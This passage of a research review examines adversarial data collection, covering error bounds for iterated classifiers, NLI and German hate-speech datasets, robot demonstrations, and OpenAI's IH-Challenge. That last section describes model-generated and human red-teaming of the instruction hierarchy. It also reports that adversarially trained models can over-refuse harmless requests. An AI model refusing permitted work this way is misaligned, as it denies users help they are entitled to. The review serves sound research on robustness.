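1. Model builders fit a classifier to the current training distribution. It gets at most a share ε of that distribution wrong.
2. Annotators find the classifier's errors on the target distribution.
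3. The organizers mix these errors, in equal parts, with the starting distribution and the errors from each earlier round. The next classifier trains on this mixture.

At the end, the classifiers from all rounds vote on each example.

These conditions are favorable, because annotators find every kind of error in its true proportion and the number of examples is unlimited. If the loop can stall under them, it can also stall in practice.

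Suppose first that ε is zero, so each classifier gets everything in its training distribution right. The second classifier has trained on all of the first one's errors and repeats none of them. The third repeats none of the errors made by the first two. No two classifiers are therefore wrong about the same example, and since a wrong majority would need two wrong votes, the majority vote is always right.

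If each classifier can get up to 5% of its training mixture wrong (ε = 0.05), it can repeat a few earlier errors. The second classifier trains on a mixture that is half ordinary data and half the first classifier's errors. Even if all its mistakes fall in the half made of errors, it repeats at most 10% of them. The first classifier is wrong on at most 5% of ordinary examples, so both are wrong on at most 0.5%. The third classifier's mixture has three equal parts, so it can get up to 15% of any one part wrong.

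The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the overlaps between their errors. The figures below assume that ordinary data match the target distribution.

| Classifiers that are both wrong | Upper limit | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | ε × 2ε = 2ε² | 0.50% |
| First and third | ε × 3ε = 3ε² | 0.75% |
| Second and third | 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² | 1.50% |
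| Any two of the three | 11ε² | 2.75% |

Three rounds therefore lower the guaranteed error from 5% to 2.75%. Because the limit depends on the square of ε, the guaranteed error falls by a larger proportion for better learners, such as from 1% to 0.11%. If ε is above about 9%, the limit is no better than the error of a single classifier.

### The floor

Shirali and colleagues then proved that some error can remain after any number of rounds. For any way of weighting the data and the votes, there is a case in which the vote stays wrong on at least ε²/8 of all examples. With ε = 0.05, that is one example in 3,200.

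The proof uses a small core of examples that every classifier gets wrong. Each classifier also makes many other errors, so the core is only 2.5% of its total errors. When annotators add those errors to the data mixture, the next classifier can get the whole core wrong and still stay within the 5% error limit. This works for 40 rounds. After that, the earlier classifiers can be reused, because each one's errors are now such a small part of the mixture that a classifier can repeat them and stay within the limit. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

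Both limits are of order ε², which is why they conclude that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds. But the upper limit, 11ε², is 88 times the lower limit, ε²/8. Error could still fall a long way after round three before reaching the lower limit, and in more favorable cases it could fall below it.

They also found a layered design that does better when ε is small. It runs a three-round loop and collects the errors of the resulting majority vote. A second three-round loop starts from ordinary data plus those errors, and a third also includes the errors of the second loop's vote. The final answer is the majority of the three loops' votes, after nine rounds of model fitting.

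The proven upper bound on this design's error is 543ε³. At ε = 0.05 the bound is 6.8%, worse than the 5% error of a single classifier. It is lower than the simple loop's bound only when ε is below about 2%. Real error could be much lower than these bounds, but a team whose models are wrong 5% of the time has no theoretical reason to take on the extra work.

### When labels are noisy

So far, every example has had a correct label that a classifier could learn. If the labels of 10% of examples are coin flips instead, any classifier gets about half of those wrong, which is 5% of all examples. With ε = 0.05, genuine errors add at most another 5%, so at least half of the errors that annotators submit are noise. After mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data, noisy examples make up at least 30% of the training data, up from 10%.

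The general theorem applies whenever the noisy share δ exceeds ε. Noise then remains a substantial share of the training mixture for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε.

This is a real concern for NLI, where annotators often label the same pair of sentences differently, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses. The blind relabeling in the 20-round study probably removed much of the noise, a defense the theory leaves out.

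Adversarial NLI offers a partial check of the theorem. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, by Williams, Thrush and Kiela, one expert sorted the dataset's 3,200 development examples by the kind of inference they require. Examples with debatable plausibility were three times as common in the third round as in the first. That fits the theorem, although some of the increase came from the new genres in round three. The share of labels that the expert considered wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%.

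### Simulated loops

A worst case may be too contrived to occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on 50,000 examples from SNLI. They kept only the examples that a base model classified correctly, so a perfect classifier existed. In each round they trained a new classifier and gave more weight to the examples it got wrong.

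Across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the vote's error leveled off above zero. Runs whose early classifiers resembled the constructed bad case tended to end with higher error. The correlation between resemblance and final error was 0.46 on CIFAR-10, using resemblance at round four, and 0.68 on SNLI, using resemblance at round six. The vote's error in those rounds did not significantly predict its final error.

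This is decent evidence that the bad case reflects a real problem. However, the classifiers were tiny. The SNLI model had 120,000 parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than RoBERTa-large, and its base version got only 61% of test examples right. The simulation also reweighted a fixed set of examples, whereas human writers can keep inventing new ones.

### Why late gains don't contradict the theory

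In the 20-round study, the dynamic arm kept improving long after round three, and its final lead over the static arm was statistically significant (p < 0.05). This result is compatible with the theorem because the theorem shows only that a bad sequence of classifiers exists, and a real project may never encounter one.

Rounds are also larger in the theory, where each one yields all of a classifier's errors. Each round of the dynamic arm yielded only about 350 usable hypotheses, so twenty of them may equal only a few theoretical rounds.

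Another difference is that the theorem concerns a vote among the classifiers from all rounds, while Wallace and colleagues tested a single model retrained on all the data. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for single models. Even with perfect learners, up to 20 classifiers in a sequence can have error rates above 5%.

Finally, the error rates of the study's models were far above the floor. Even if ε were as high as the best dynamic model's error rate of 15.6%, the floor would be only 0.3%. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was starting to level off, but the models were too far from the floor for it to be the cause. The leveling off more likely reflects the limits of RoBERTa, or of what it can learn from 7,000 examples.

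### One study, two citations

Researchers have cited the 20-round study for nearly opposite conclusions. Shirali and colleagues cite it, together with Kaushik and colleagues' randomized study, to show that adversarial collection doesn't necessarily improve performance or robustness, while Williams and colleagues cite it to show that dynamic collection has "training-time benefits".

Both citations are partly right, because the dynamic data helped on the expert test but not on HANS or MNLI-mismatched. Neither covers both results, so a reader who knows the study only through one of them will miss the other result. Williams and Kiela were two of the study's four authors, so their citation isn't an independent endorsement.

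Their analysis of Adversarial NLI is more useful as evidence of how writers respond to retraining. Numbers often fooled the first-round model, and 40.8% of that round's development examples depended on them. The share fell to 38.5% in the second round and 20.3% in the third. Writers may have used numbers less because retraining had fixed the weakness, but most of the drop came in the third round, when a change in the source texts could also explain it. The first two rounds used the opening lines of Wikipedia articles, which tend to be full of dates and ages.

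### Four rounds of German hate speech

In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) applied the dynamic method to detecting German hate speech. They used Dynabench with a model in the loop, which they retrained after each of four rounds. The resulting dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 examples.

Each round of data collection used a different source of examples, in case annotators ran out of ideas. In the first, annotators wrote freely. In the second, they mostly checked translated English examples that the model had misclassified. In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hate speech, nearly always wrongly. In the fourth, they edited difficult examples so that the correct label changed.

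Training on all four rounds raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD's own test set (from 62.3 to 82.2) and HateCheck, an existing suite of test sentences. Performance fell slightly on ordinary data from the web. The HateCheck result supports dynamic collection more strongly than the 20-round study's results on outside datasets do. But Goldzycher and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinarily collected data, so some of the gain may come from having thousands of new examples.

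They also compared the rounds at equal size by adding 800 examples from each to the original training data. The table shows the effect on HateCheck accuracy, which was 76.8% before the examples were added.

| Source of the 800 examples | Hate speech in the source | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, free writing | 46.0% | +2.8 |
| Round 2, mostly translations | 73.6% | +1.2 |
| Round 3, newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 |
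| Round 4, mostly edited examples | 39.4% | +1.3 |
| All four rounds mixed | 42.4% | +9.8 |

The mixture did far better than any single round. Adding the entire training set of about 7,700 examples raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and the mixture achieved four fifths of that gain with about a tenth of the data.

Goldzycher and colleagues credit the combination of methods for the gain. Label balance may explain part of it, since the second round was mostly hate speech and the third had almost none. But it can't explain all of it, because the first round was nearly balanced and gained only 2.8 points. Variety seems to matter a lot, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of retraining because the model and the method changed together.

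### Robots and a second person

In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe a different method from DADC, despite the similar name. They trained a robot to put fruit on plates by having a person operate it remotely. In the adversarial version, a second person moved the objects or changed the instruction during the task. There was no model in the loop and no retraining between rounds.

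A model trained on 20% of the adversarial data succeeded in 65% of trials on average, compared with 24% for a model trained on all the ordinary data. A model trained on all the adversarial data succeeded in 89%. The full datasets were similar in size, at 96,000 and 90,000 video frames, and took about the same time per frame to collect, though the adversarial one needed two people.

The comparison favors the adversarial data because the trials included objects in unfamiliar positions and disturbances like those in the adversarial training data, while the ordinary demonstrations contained neither. On the standard table with objects in their usual places, the model trained on ordinary demonstrations nearly matched the one trained on adversarial data. A comparison using ordinary demonstrations with more varied starting positions would have been fairer.

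Still, Huang and colleagues benefited greatly from more varied data without showing anyone a model's predictions. This makes it more plausible that some of the gain in the 20-round study came from variety that ordinary writers could also have produced with the right incentive.

### A model that writes the examples

OpenAI's IH-Challenge is closer to DADC, except that a language model writes the examples. It trains models to follow the instruction hierarchy, a rule for deciding which instruction to follow when they conflict, such as when a user contradicts the company that runs the service. Eric Wallace, the first author of the 20-round study, helped introduce the instruction hierarchy in 2024.

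In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), one model wrote conflicting instructions and tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, the model in training. GPT-5-Mini learned from each batch by reinforcement learning, so it was updated continuously rather than between rounds. The writing model never changed, but its examples still became harder because it had to fool a model that kept improving.

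Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to try to make the models break the hierarchy. These testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The gains extended to some kinds of conversation absent from training, but users' preference scores for the model's answers fell from 46% to 40%.

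Guo and colleagues included only tasks that a short program could grade, which avoids most of the label noise that affects NLI. They also found that adversarial training can create its own shortcut, because a model can avoid breaking rules by refusing too much. When they left out the harmless requests designed to prevent this, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

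The experiment shows that the whole procedure works on a much newer model. But it had no arm in which GPT-5-Mini trained on examples written against a fixed version, so it doesn't measure how much the continual updating contributed.

### NLI today and the missing repeat

Wallace and colleagues called it "vital" to run similar experiments on other tasks and with more premises. No one appears to have published a many-round comparison of the three arms with a current language model.

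Recent NLI scores are also scarce because developers of large models rarely report them. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu et al., 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The best reached 80% to 90% on some NLI datasets, but none exceeded 70% on the third round of Adversarial NLI. Today's leading models are much more capable, so these results don't show how well they would do, and their scores on that round don't seem to have been published.

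Researchers still use Adversarial NLI, however. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses the dataset's third round to study how the length of the examples in a prompt affects language models. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) replaces the text with graphs of simple facts, which lowers accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on Adversarial NLI. Adding 600,000 training pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raises accuracy on Adversarial NLI by only 0.6 points. More ordinary training data still seems to help little on adversarial examples, at least in that system.

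Ambiguous examples caused little trouble with RoBERTa but would be a problem if the experiment were repeated with a current model. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. Writers trying to fool an even stronger model would probably produce many examples with disputed labels and expose few real weaknesses, which is the situation in the label-noise theorem when δ is larger than ε.

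Harder material might help. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models still had room to improve on inferences from mathematical texts, but they have improved so much at mathematics since then that this may no longer be true. The other option is to choose tasks whose answers a program can check, as in IH-Challenge, but that would leave out most of ordinary language.
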